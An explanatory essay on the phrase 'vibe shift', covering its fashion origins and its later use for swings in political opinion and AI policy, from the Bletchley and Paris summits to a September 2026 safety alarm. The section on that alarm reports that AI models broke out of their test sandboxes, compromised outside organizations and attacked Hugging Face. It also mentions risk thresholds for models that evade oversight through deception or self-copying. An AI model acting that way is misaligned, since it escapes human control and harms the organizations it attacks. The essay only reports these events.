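# "Vibe shift" as a name for swings of opinion about AI

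## Where "vibe shift" came from and how its meaning widened

A vibe shift is a fast change in the cultural mood that makes the earlier mood feel dated. Sean Monahan, an American trend forecaster, brought the phrase into use in June 2021 in an essay on fashion, music and young people's tastes. New York magazine made it famous eight months later. By January 2025, newspaper columnists were using it for the cultural change that came with Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and writers on AI have since used it for swings in opinion about AI.

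The "vibe" in the phrase is roughly the style of a period. In *“Vibe shift” and the shifting meaning of “vibe”*, published in It's Her Factory, Robin James uses Monahan's example of a young woman whose low-rise jeans, trucker hat and platform shoes made her look to him like a visitor from the early 2000s. The combination, rather than any single item, identifies the period, and a vibe shift is the point at which such a combination stops looking current.

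### Monahan's eras

Monahan was one of the five founders of K-HOLE, a New York collective that published mock-corporate trend reports as free PDFs between 2011 and 2016. Its best-known word is "normcore", which had already appeared in a webcomic in 2008. K-HOLE used it in 2013 for an attitude, the freedom of not needing to be special. A New York magazine article the next year used it to mean dressing in plain clothes, and that became the usual meaning. The meaning of "vibe shift" changed in a similar way, and there is also a dispute over who used it first.

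After K-HOLE, Monahan started a newsletter called 8Ball, where he published his essay on June 9, 2021, according to Weaver's *The forgotten history of the vibe shift*. The essay divided the recent past into eras with double names. Artnet News' *The Culturati Are Betting on a Vibe Shift* lists three of them with their markers. Hipster/Indie ran from about 2003 to 2009 and was marked by guitar bands such as Arcade Fire, fussy cocktail bars and the Williamsburg district of Brooklyn. Post-Internet/Techno Revival ran from about 2010 to 2016, with normcore and clothes like those in *The Matrix*. Hypebeast/Woke began around 2016, and its markers were sneaker resale, street protest and displays of political virtue (a hypebeast is a person who chases fashionable streetwear).

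Monahan says little about why each era ended beyond describing what replaced it. Five years later, in *the next vibe shift*, Monahan (2026) recalled that social media became ubiquitous and electronic beats displaced the folksy stomping and clapping of hipster music. The next mood took off as a backlash to Trump's election in 2016, peaked with the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, and ended with the pandemic restrictions in 2021. His reason for its decline is that what goes up must come down. An Artnet News columnist gave a fuller explanation, arguing that moralizing about culture tires people out, companies and celebrities take over the activist vocabulary until it means very little, and frivolity then feels fresh again. The columnist then partly withdrew this account as too neat, since styles do not spread in isolation.

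The names and dates have also changed. The list that circulated in 2022 ended the Hypebeast/Woke era in 2020, but Monahan now says 2021. He would also rather call the second era "Social Media • EDM" (electronic dance music). The boundaries he drew therefore depend partly on hindsight.

### The Cut makes the phrase famous

On February 16, 2022, The Cut, New York magazine's site for style and women's interests, published Allison P. Davis's *A Vibe Shift Is Coming. Will Any of Us Survive It?* Davis had interviewed Monahan and explained his idea that the culture sometimes changes and "a once-dominant social wavelength starts to feel dated", a line that MetaFilter's *The Vibes They Are a-Changin'* (2022) quoted the same day. Failing to "survive" a shift means keeping the tastes of the previous era. Monahan assured Davis that this was all right and that anyone who felt comfortable in 2012 could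 stay there, but Davis still worried.

Neither of them could say precisely what was coming. Monahan guessed that rock music and nostalgia for the 2000s would return. According to Artnet News, the New York tastemakers seemed to hope that going to parties would be cool again. Part of the forecast came true. Weaver notes that the digital cameras of the early 2000s came back, but low-rise jeans mostly did not.

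Readers were mocking the article within hours. Know Your Meme's *Vibe Shift* records a still from the film *Tenet* whose caption reveals that the whole operation was a vibe shift, and a tweet with about 3,000 likes telling Davis that this was just a description of getting older. Another reader, who found the piece convincing, called it the first trend story written before anyone knew what the trend was. Hayes (2022), in *The Only Vibe Shifts I Will Accept*, called the phrase "a trend about trends". HuffPost UK's *9 Reasons We're Not Here For The 'Vibe Shift' Everyone's Talking About* asked who had the time or energy. Amtrak, the American passenger railroad, said it was in favor. Artnet News compared this kind of forecasting to astrology and suggested that the phrase caught on because it was "big and squishy".

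An essayist excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Internet Is Already Over* (2022) remembered people mocking Davis's article for a day or two before it disappeared from view. But the phrase stayed in use, and by 2023 it could mean a change in almost anything. London's Telegraph had already put it in a headline about the Bank of England and interest rates. Holliday (2023), in *We will survive!*, found that Google searches for "vibe shift" peaked with Davis's article, but that a Yahoo News writer used it unironically in August 2023 for the public response to rising COVID-19 cases. Holliday, a linguist, took this as evidence that the expression had entered the mainstream vocabulary, at least for the time being.

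### Who used it first

Monahan popularized the phrase, but it is less certain that he coined it. The other candidate is angelicism01, an anonymous writer (or several) whose newsletter mixes critical theory, religion and heavy irony. The newsletter belonged to the scene around Dimes Square, a few blocks of downtown Manhattan that drew skateboarders, artists and people with a taste for transgression. According to Smith, in *Being and Dimes*, angelicism01 coined "vibe shift" in a tweet on June 6, 2021, three days before Monahan's essay.

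The support for this is thin. The tweet no longer exists, and Smith shows no copy of it. According to Know Your Meme's entry *Angelicism01*, the account claimed credit for the phrase's popularity on February 17, 2022, the day after Davis's article drew attention to it. *The Lore Zone*, Marrs and Dingsun's study of how online groups build shared memories, offers better evidence. In a passage reproduced in HfK Bremen's *How to Read the Internet*, it describes an online community with its own "vibe shift", which Monahan's forecast then turned into a story about trends. That makes earlier use in these circles likely, but it doesn't show who used the phrase first. Holliday also cautions that people in general are bad at knowing where they picked up a term, and Merriam-Webster mostly declines to rule on such disputes. The phrase also combines two common words that anyone might have put together.

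The phrase's origin matters for more than credit, because the scene meant something different by it. For Smith, the vibe shift was the moment when a small group understood that the internet had changed from an accessory to culture into the place where culture is made. Almost none of that meaning remained when the phrase appeared in New York magazine.

### From fashion to politics

Politics played a minor part in Monahan's version from early on. He told Davis that people were losing interest in the culture war and cancel culture, which he attributed to fatigue after a very politicized decade. That fatigue didn't imply a turn to the right. Weaver reports that Monahan did not trace the start of the shift to the New Right subculture of Dimes Square until a follow-up.

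In February 2024, Santiago Pliego's *Vibe Shift* gave the phrase a definite political direction. It starts with James Damore, the engineer Google fired in 2017 over a memo that disputed the company's account of why fewer women than men work in technology. Pliego thinks that a few years later Damore could have posted the same argument to an audience of tens of millions. He describes the shift as a return to "Reality," in which people say things they had kept quiet about, turn back to family, nation and Christianity, and turn away from bureaucrats and credentialed experts. He writes that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter accelerated the shift and "perhaps directly caused" it. Pliego capitalizes "Vibe Shift" and treats it as a single, welcome event, whereas Monahan described a series of shifts, none better than the one before.

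The historian Niall Ferguson then applied the phrase to world affairs. Ferguson (2024), in *The Vibe Shift Goes Global*, admits that hipsters and hypebeasts meant nothing to him and that the term "finally clicked" when Pliego applied it to tech. In the passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Vibe Shift*, he says the shift reached American politics on the night of November 5, 2024, when Trump won, and went global almost at once. For Ferguson, its essence is escalation as opposed to de-escalation, with strength back in favor abroad and diversity committees out of favor at home. His usage keeps little of Monahan's subject except the idea that one mood can replace another quickly.

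In January 2025 Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, wrote in *Why Trump's, GOP's slim victories don't feel that way* that the election was close, "but the vibes have been a rout". Trump had won the popular vote by 1.5 points, the smallest margin since 2000 and smaller than Hillary Clinton's in 2016, when she lost the presidency. The Republican majority in the House was the thinnest since the Great Depression, and none of the 11 races for governor changed the party in power. Yet both parties behaved as if the country had repudiated the left.

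He gave four reasons for the gap:

- Trump and his allies lived on social media and fought for attention there, while most Democrats left it to their staff.
- Chief executives, above all in technology, had come to resent their own employees, and the election gave them cover to drop diversity programs and climate pledges they no longer wanted.
- Trump's victory felt like a win for a certain kind of man, after years in which the future was supposed to be female.
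- Joe Biden took up so little public attention that politics went on revolving around Trump even while Biden was president.

Klein's argument depends on a distinction that the phrase tends to blur, between elite opinion and public opinion. Elite opinion is what politicians, officials, executives, journalists and commentators say and believe, while public opinion is what representative surveys find that the population thinks. Elections also count ordinary people, and in 2024 the vote had shifted much less than what elites were saying. Klein suspected that the mood was already near its peak. In December 2025, Klein declared it over in *The Trump ‘vibe shift’ peaked a long time ago* (Klein, 2025), citing Trump's approval ratings in the low 40s and below and easy Democratic wins for governor in New Jersey and Virginia.

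By this time, writers no longer always credited Monahan with the phrase. Yglesias (2025), in *The Vibes They Are a-Shiftin'*, credited the economist Tyler Cowen with naming the shift in July 2024, three years after Monahan's essay. Cowen's blog post had listed reasons why the culture was moving toward Trump, and Klein had built on it. James Duesterberg, in the essay excerpted by RealClearBooks as *Vibe Drift* (2025), remembered the older history and found it funny that "Very Serious People" in Washington now used a term from a neighborhood of trust-fund skateboarders.

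### Monahan's restatement in December 2026

Monahan returned to the subject on December 5, 2026, a month after midterm elections in which the Republicans lost heavily. He still defines a vibe shift broadly, as a change in tone, mood and "aesthetic texture" that starts in subcultures and then reaches the mainstream at alarming speed. He insists that such shifts are infrequent, coming less often than new trends but more often than once a decade. He dates them to about 2010, 2016, 2021 and now 2026, which is one every five or six years.

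He now calls the era that began in 2021 "Anti-Woke • Trad", with Dimes Square, Catholicism and "vice signaling" (the reverse of displaying one's virtue) as its markers. He says he had not named it at the time. According to Ferguson, writing in 2024, he called it "Pilled/Scene". Both accounts can be true if he came up with that label after the first essay, but then he has since renamed this era too.

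Monahan thinks that mood is over as well, and that the new one is depressed, cynical and turned inward. He says people talk less about politics and more about their health and looks, and are embarrassed by how much they use their phones. AI use is "scorned", in his account, and those who do use it mostly treat Claude or ChatGPT as a substitute for a Google search that no longer works. He says Americans now believe either that Silicon Valley is lying about how dangerous its AI is in order to defraud investors, or that it is building a machine that will kill everyone. He has some evidence for the hostility, since by his account every ballot measure to ban or restrict data centers passed, from Kansas to California. But the claim that AI use is scorned is one practiced observer's impression, with no survey or usage figures cited to support it. A vote against a nearby data center does not show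 what the voter thinks of people who use a chatbot.

### Describing a change and explaining it

Monahan also writes that vibe shifts influence what people eat, buy and think. This claim treats the shift as a cause, so it goes beyond saying that the mood has changed, but the two claims are easy to confuse.

Suppose a café that was full every morning in spring is half empty by October. One regular says the place has gone out of fashion. This is a description, because it states that something changed without giving a cause. Another regular blames the office building across the street, which closed in August. This is an explanation, because it names a cause specifically enough for evidence to count against it. The owner can check whether weekday trade fell more than weekend trade and whether the fall began in August. If the tables were already empty in June, the second regular is wrong. Sales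 records can't test the first regular's remark in the same way, yet many people would give that answer if asked why the café was empty.

A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Vibecession* proposed much the same test for explanations of the "vibecession", the persistent gloom of the years after 2021. An explanation has to account for the sharp drop in sentiment in 2021 specifically. Blaming phones, the media or inequality isn't enough without also explaining why they got worse at that time.

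Political writing about the "vibe shift" includes both dates and proposed causes. Ferguson's statement that the shift hit American politics on election night gives a date but no cause. Klein's four factors are candidate causes, as is Pliego's suggestion about Twitter, which is specific enough to check against the dates. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, eight months after Davis's article and more than a year after Monahan's essay, so it cannot have started the shift they were writing about, though it may well have sped it up. Pliego could reply that he means a different shift, since the phrase doesn't specify which one.

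## Two swings in AI opinion that were given the name

Writers on AI have used the phrase for two swings in particular. The first came around the Paris summit of February 2025, when governments and companies turned from AI safety to acceleration. AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Acceleration is the view that the world should build and adopt AI faster, with few new rules. The second swing came in September 2026, when fears about safety returned and drew far more attention than before. Both were mainly swings in elite opinion, but different people changed what they were saying each time.

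### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which mainly covers "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories warned that people could misuse these models, or fail to control them because the models' behavior did not match what humans intended, and that the result could be "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

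The same governments also praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and agreed to consider rules that were proportionate and "pro-innovation". They promised to study the risks together and develop policies in response, but none of this was legally binding.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, a new government body that would do such testing.

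The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

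A day later, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said such a threshold might cover, for example, a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China attended but did not sign. The companies' frameworks and the countries' proposals were due by the following summit, in France.

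### The Paris summit

France called its summit of February 10 and 11, 2025, the AI Action Summit. British officials were already using the name in May 2024, so it was not a late reaction to events. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, explains "action" as adoption, meaning that people and businesses should start using AI. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. The larger size made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors.

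President Emmanuel Macron said France had secured investment commitments of €109 billion and advertised its nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for AI ("plug, baby, plug"). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged, and said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

Executives spoke the same way. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published them by then, but CSIS found that none presented its framework at the summit. They showed new products instead. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes attention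 as having moved almost entirely to competition. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that the vibes had shifted and would shift again.

### Vance's speech

The speech people remember was by JD Vance, the American vice president, who was on his first foreign trip in office. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which had given the Bletchley summit its name.

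His four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should make workers more productive without replacing them. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for how it treats online speech and its privacy law, the GDPR, for what it costs small firms. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

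Vance also questioned the motives of those demanding the strictest rules, who he said were very often companies that already dominated the market. Large firms can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up, so on his argument politicians should ask whom a proposed safety rule really protects.

This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the risks are real. Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, written after the speech, agreed that policymakers should guard against industry capture, and said that keeping his independence was part of why he had left OpenAI. But he pointed out that people outside the large companies gave the same warnings, and that company leaders had little to gain from raising catastrophic risks under the new administration. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting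 Policy Landscape* (2025), thought that DeepSeek had disproved the charge of protectionism. The Chinese company had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Its success does suggest that incumbents can't easily keep rivals out, though some might still try.

Near the end of his speech, Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Most coverage ignored this line, but Brundage took it seriously and thought Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks. He also noted that Vance wanted to protect AI technology and chips from theft, and suggested that security might keep political support after "safety" had gained a bad reputation.

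### The declaration and the two refusals

The summit's final statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. CSIS counts 61 signatories, while Climate Action counts 63, including 61 countries. Late additions may explain the difference. By every count, China signed, and the United States and Britain did not.

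The official documents still mentioned AI safety, although Caroli wrote that it seemed to have disappeared from them. The signatories said that AI's benefits depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. But they wrote nothing about catastrophic harm or losing control of AI, and they only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The one risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to the integrity of information. The documents don't include the shared thresholds that 27 countries had meant to propose by this date.

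The United States and Britain gave very different reasons for their refusals. According to CSIS, the American delegation reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. On that account, Britain found the text too weak on the kind of danger that Bletchley had focused on.

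Tasioulas, Cofone and Green doubted the British explanation. They wrote in *Expert Comment* that Britain was aligning itself with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU did. Both motives could have played a part. The British government's action three days later fits its stated reason fairly well, though it would also have pleased Washington.

### Britain renames its institute

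On February 14, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as AI-assisted weapons development, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it would have a new team for criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to explore uses of AI in public services.

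*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the new name as a significant change of approach. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. On catastrophic risk, the evidence mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth. In a written statement ten days later, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

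The clearest loss was the focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government was leaving out harms it had earlier promised to address. The government dropped bias along with the word "safety" and kept its concern about losing control of AI, which is the reverse of what someone would have concluded from the name alone.

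### Who welcomed the turn

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is the most enthusiastic response. R Street called the Biden administration's policy "fear-based" and complained that groups at earlier summits had wanted to slow or even pause AI. It praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. R Street thinks people should be free to innovate without asking permission.

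Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. They liked the Paris declaration because it dealt with human rights, sustainability and the future of work, and they regretted that democratic governments had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They took Vance's point about dominant companies seriously, but doubted that his administration would enforce antitrust law against them. R Street was pleased to see less regulation coming, but the Oxford group did not support acceleration. It hoped that less talk of extinction would make room for more regulation of everyday harms.

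Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, found the summit energizing. She wanted governments to follow "science, not science fiction", and to set guardrails that still protected innovation.

The critics objected that governments were relaxing just as the technology was becoming more powerful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", although his company signed its agreement with Britain the same week. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, thought the declaration so vague that it urged countries not to sign. Reich regretted that safety had become an afterthought while the heads of the leading laboratories were predicting that AI would soon be radically transformative. He traced the turn to French ambition, the movement for openly shared AI models, and DeepSeek. DeepSeek may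 explain some of the talk in Paris about competition, but it can't explain the summit's name, which the organizers had chosen months before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

### Whose talk changed in 2025

Washington and London had both changed governments, which can change official language without any individual changing their mind. Joe Biden's administration had joined the Bletchley declaration, and Donald Trump's refused to join the Paris one. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and a Labour government renamed it.

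Macron and von der Leyen, by contrast, had both been in office since before Bletchley. France and the EU signed the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, but fifteen months later both leaders were talking mostly about investment. CSIS noticed that when Macron described a European model of AI, he cited creativity, intellectual property and the protection of children. He left out fundamental rights and trustworthiness, which had been central to EU policy since 2020. Google and the French company Mistral had both made the Seoul safety commitments, but in Paris their chief executives argued for acceleration.

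Many specialists did not change their views. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had led an international report on AI safety published shortly before the summit, spoke at a series of side events. According to CSIS, several of these events dealt with loss of human control, so people were still discussing the subject, though away from the main stage.

### The alarm of September 2026

On September 7, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself and gambling with people's lives. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, that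 the post received 159 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply received 41 million views.

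These are very large numbers, but a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so view counts don't measure how many people were persuaded.

Little of this was new. Newton admits that Coxon's post didn't impress him much at first because he had heard such things so often. Another Anthropic safety researcher, distressed about the pace of progress, had resigned in February to study poetry, which caused a minor stir. Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years, and in a 2022 talk he guessed that a model would kill us if it thought it could.

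Newton says people listened this time because events had prepared them. Anthropic's models had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and had compromised at least three outside organizations. OpenAI's AI had also attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Over the weekend before Coxon's post, OpenAI had published worried posts of its own, including one in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was badly unprepared for AI that improves itself. Newton adds that the public had already been turning against AI, a claim that surveys can test. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

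Kahn (2026) gives a similar account in Fortune, in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, and credits a colleague's reporting. Coverage of Hugging Face and other "rogue AI" episodes had made loss of control an acceptable subject, and many people had by then used AI agents themselves. Kahn thinks the timing also helped, since Anthropic was about to go public. The February resignation offers some support for both writers, because it came with a similar warning seven months earlier and had much less effect, so the warning alone can't have been enough. But the incidents were not the only difference, since Coxon accused two companies by name and a senior colleague backed him in public.

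### From posts to politics

Before that week, Kahn writes, American politicians who discussed AI regulation talked about data centers, utility bills, jobs, education and civil liberties, and rarely mentioned extinction. Newton points to two signs that this was changing. Earlier in September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and direct the government to seek international agreements to the same end. Newton thought the bill's prospects were unclear.

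The other sign came from a Republican, Senator Josh Hawley. On September 10, he opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack through the subcommittee he chairs and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless". An inquiry commits a senator to much less than a ban does, but this one gave Newton grounds to call the concern bipartisan.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune on September 11 that he favored an industry-wide slowdown coordinated with his rivals, and hinted that talks had begun. Amodei then published a post calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading laboratories in democratic countries. He noted that some of this coordination might need an antitrust exemption, since competitors can't normally agree to hold back their products. He also promised to have independent evaluators permanently on site at Anthropic. Both men had spoken about grave risks before,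 but their public support for a joint slowdown was new.

Journalists also changed, at least in what they covered. Newton wrote that existential risk had once been "a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" and was now what everyone was talking about. Kahn found that the warnings had dominated the news for a week, and Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), written for TIME, described growing alarm inside the industry. Hubinger's own view had hardly changed since 2022. People who had previously ignored researchers like him changed the most in how they talked.

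### Trump dismisses the warnings

In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reported on September 10 that the Pentagon had rejected a warning about AI extinction risk, while AI researchers backed it. A day later, in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, Constantin (2026) reported that laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the EU had called for limits that week, but Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction. Trump's priority was to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

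Trump's language became harsher as the calls for a slowdown grew. On September 13, after Amodei's post, he blamed "negative" forces (The New Indian Express, *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces*, 2026). By September 15 he was calling the fear of extinction a hoax and attacking Amodei personally. He held that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). The headline of Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*, uses the title Trump gave himself.

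Trump's priorities were much the same as those Vance had set out in Paris, with American leadership first. But Trump gave almost no weight to concerns about safety, which Vance had given some consideration.

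## Whether the term explains a change or only reports one

Writers have called the Paris summit and the alarm of September 2026 vibe shifts. The term names these swings, but it explains something only if a mood can cause events, and Monahan thinks it can. His critics think that talk of vibes mostly shows what a small group of people believe about everyone else. Some add that it distracts from the real causes.

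### How a mood spreads

Monahan relies on the adoption lifecycle, a model of how a new product or idea spreads from a few people to nearly everyone. His example is the iPhone, which spread from Steve Jobs to people all over America. Innovators, who are technologists, theorists, artists and designers, create the new thing. Early adopters then try it. Monahan describes them as affluent, adventurous consumers, and includes among them the influencers and intellectuals who bring new technology and culture to the market. If mainstream consumers like the new thing, it finally reaches the late mass adopters, whom he calls "normies".

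He thinks this works for ideas as well as for software. In the era he calls Anti-Woke • Trad, the innovators would be the artists and newsletter writers of Dimes Square. The early adopters would be the podcasters, columnists and technology investors who picked up their attitudes, and the normies would be the voters who moved toward Trump in 2024.

Monahan calls politics a "lagging indicator", an economist's term for a figure, such as unemployment, that changes only after the economy has turned. He says politicians mostly respond to moods, and use campaigns to test new ones as much as to create them. In his view, the November 2026 midterms made clear that something had already shifted. Elon Musk spent $200 million on candidates in Texas, but they all lost, and the state went Democratic for the first time in decades.

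Monahan does more than report that the mood changed. He puts events in an order, so evidence about dates could count against him. If politicians were regularly the first to express a new mood, he would be wrong.

The lifecycle's weak point is the condition that mainstream consumers must like the new thing. Many enthusiasms never spread beyond a few blocks of Manhattan, and the lifecycle doesn't explain why others do, so Monahan has to find the reason case by case. Velcro City's *get into the trenches* quotes him giving one such reason, that progressive millennials had declared total victory in 2020, then realized it was Pyrrhic and that they would have to walk back activist overreach. That explanation is more useful than his remark that what goes up must come down.

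### Causes of the mood, and the mood as a cause

The economist Tyler Cowen, whose blog is popular in Silicon Valley, approached the subject from the other end. His post of July 2024, "The change in vibes — why did they happen?", took the shift as a fact and asked what had caused it. Read, in *The "is Twitter real?" election*, quotes Cowen's starting point, which was that Trump had lost an election and had a felony conviction, yet was now "a clear favorite" to win the next one. Cowen gave 19 reasons, including these:

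- Trump's team understood social media, while only a modest part of the Democratic establishment did.
- The loss of American industry had affected public opinion more, and for longer, than people first expected.
- Men were moving to the Republicans in reaction to the "feminization" of society.
- People were tired of "woke" politics and saw disorder at the border and abroad.
- Democrats were on average less happy than conservatives, and Americans had noticed, "if only subconsciously".
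- Democrats had attacked the big technology companies, which cost them few votes but a good deal of money and social standing.

Several of these are specific enough to check, and Read checked some. Cowen also wrote that support for trans people was not a winning issue for Democrats, and Read replied that Republican campaigns against trans rights had consistently lost. Read found the point about happiness circular, since it amounts to saying the vibes were bad for Democrats because Democrats had bad vibes. Cowen left out abortion and barely mentioned inflation, which Read thought odd for an economist.

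Cowen's claim that universities had lost credibility had better support. Read thought it was true only on Twitter, but a reader then pointed to a Gallup poll in which confidence in higher education had fallen by 36 points among Republicans and 9 points among Democrats.

But even if every item on the list were correct, social media and lost factories would explain the change, and "vibe shift" would only name the result. The term explains something only if the mood causes something else.

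Klein comes closest to showing this. He had doubted Cowen's post in 2024 because the polls showed no change that large. By January 2025 he thought he might have been right about the polls but that Cowen had been right about the culture, a concession Cowen reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Ezra Klein on the vibe shift* (2025). In December, Klein argued that the cultural mood had given Trump's movement a momentum that the election result didn't justify, and that this encouraged it to overreach with tariffs and deportations, which raised prices. A change of 175,000 votes in the right states would have made Kamala Harris president, and polls showed that voters had mainly wanted lower prices.

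In this account, the mood had an effect that the votes alone would not have had. But the account depends on Trump having behaved differently because of the mood, and Klein himself doubted that any Trump administration would have been modest.

### Whose opinion the vibes record

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, answered Cowen the same day in Programmable Mutter's *What Should We Do With Vibes-Based Analysis?* He defines the vibes as "a given political elite's theory of public opinion". The theory covers what the elite thinks the public believes and what it wants the public to believe. More rarely, it includes beliefs that the elite wishes the public did not hold but has to acknowledge. The vibes therefore contain some information about the public, but usually much more about the elite.

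Farrell accused Cowen of mistaking what the Silicon Valley right believed about Americans for what Americans believed. He was willing to bet that anyone could find at least a dozen of Cowen's points in the recent Twitter feeds of half a dozen prominent figures in that group. Cowen's omission of abortion rights, tariffs and the stability of democracy also fitted this reading, since the group preferred not to discuss them.

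He thought the vibes mattered. Elites decide how to spend their money and whom to support partly by what they think the public wants, so even a mistaken theory can have large effects.

An academic who commented under Farrell's post doubted that surveys could reveal "the ground truth of vibes" and preferred a quantitative analysis of Twitter. Burke gives broader reasons for distrusting polls in *Of Course Ganz Is Right About Polls*. He argues that people's answers depend on who is asking and what they think the answer is for, and that many people hold contradictory or half-formed opinions. Pollsters also assume that the people they question form a public that thinks together. Burke imagines asking American farmers, African cultivators and Central Asian herders whether they are tired of superhero films. The survey would produce a percentage, but the respondents would never have considered the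 question together.

The objection is especially strong for moods, which consist partly of what people feel free to say in front of others. People might give a pollster the same private answers in 2020 and 2025 but say them at work only in 2025. The survey would show no change, although the mood in the office had changed a great deal.

Still, this doesn't answer Farrell's complaint about Cowen's post. Farrell had asked for evidence, which need not be a poll, and said Cowen gave none. Twitter is also a flawed measure of vibes. Read points out that its users are a skewed sample of the population, that its mood can reverse within days, and that it broadly reflects what elites in politics, media, technology and finance believe. Measuring vibes there would mostly capture the views of an elite, as one would expect from Farrell's definition.

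Surveys can also detect some moods if the questions are good. A commenter under Burke's essay recalled that people had recently told pollsters that the economy was bad but their own finances were good, whereas in 2009 they would have called both bad. The gap between the recent answers is evidence of gloom beyond personal hardship.

### What the mood consists of

Becca Rothfeld objects that "vibe shift" is too vague to be a clear idea, and that the people using the term haven't supplied enough evidence that it describes anything more than a trend among trendsetters. John Ganz summarizes both objections in his newsletter Unpopular Front.

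Yglesias, who thinks the shift was real, ran into the first problem himself when he asked what the "propositional content" of the new right-wing vibe was, meaning what its adherents now held to be true. He said he didn't know whether they wanted to return to the more conservative America of 2005 or move on to something new. This makes the idea hard to test, because it is hard to tell when people have abandoned a belief without knowing what the belief was.

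Monahan's model provides an answer to Rothfeld's second objection, but only in hindsight. If moods spread along the adoption lifecycle, a real shift should first appear as a trend among trendsetters. A fad that is about to die looks the same at that stage, so the model can't distinguish the two until the mood has reached everyone else.

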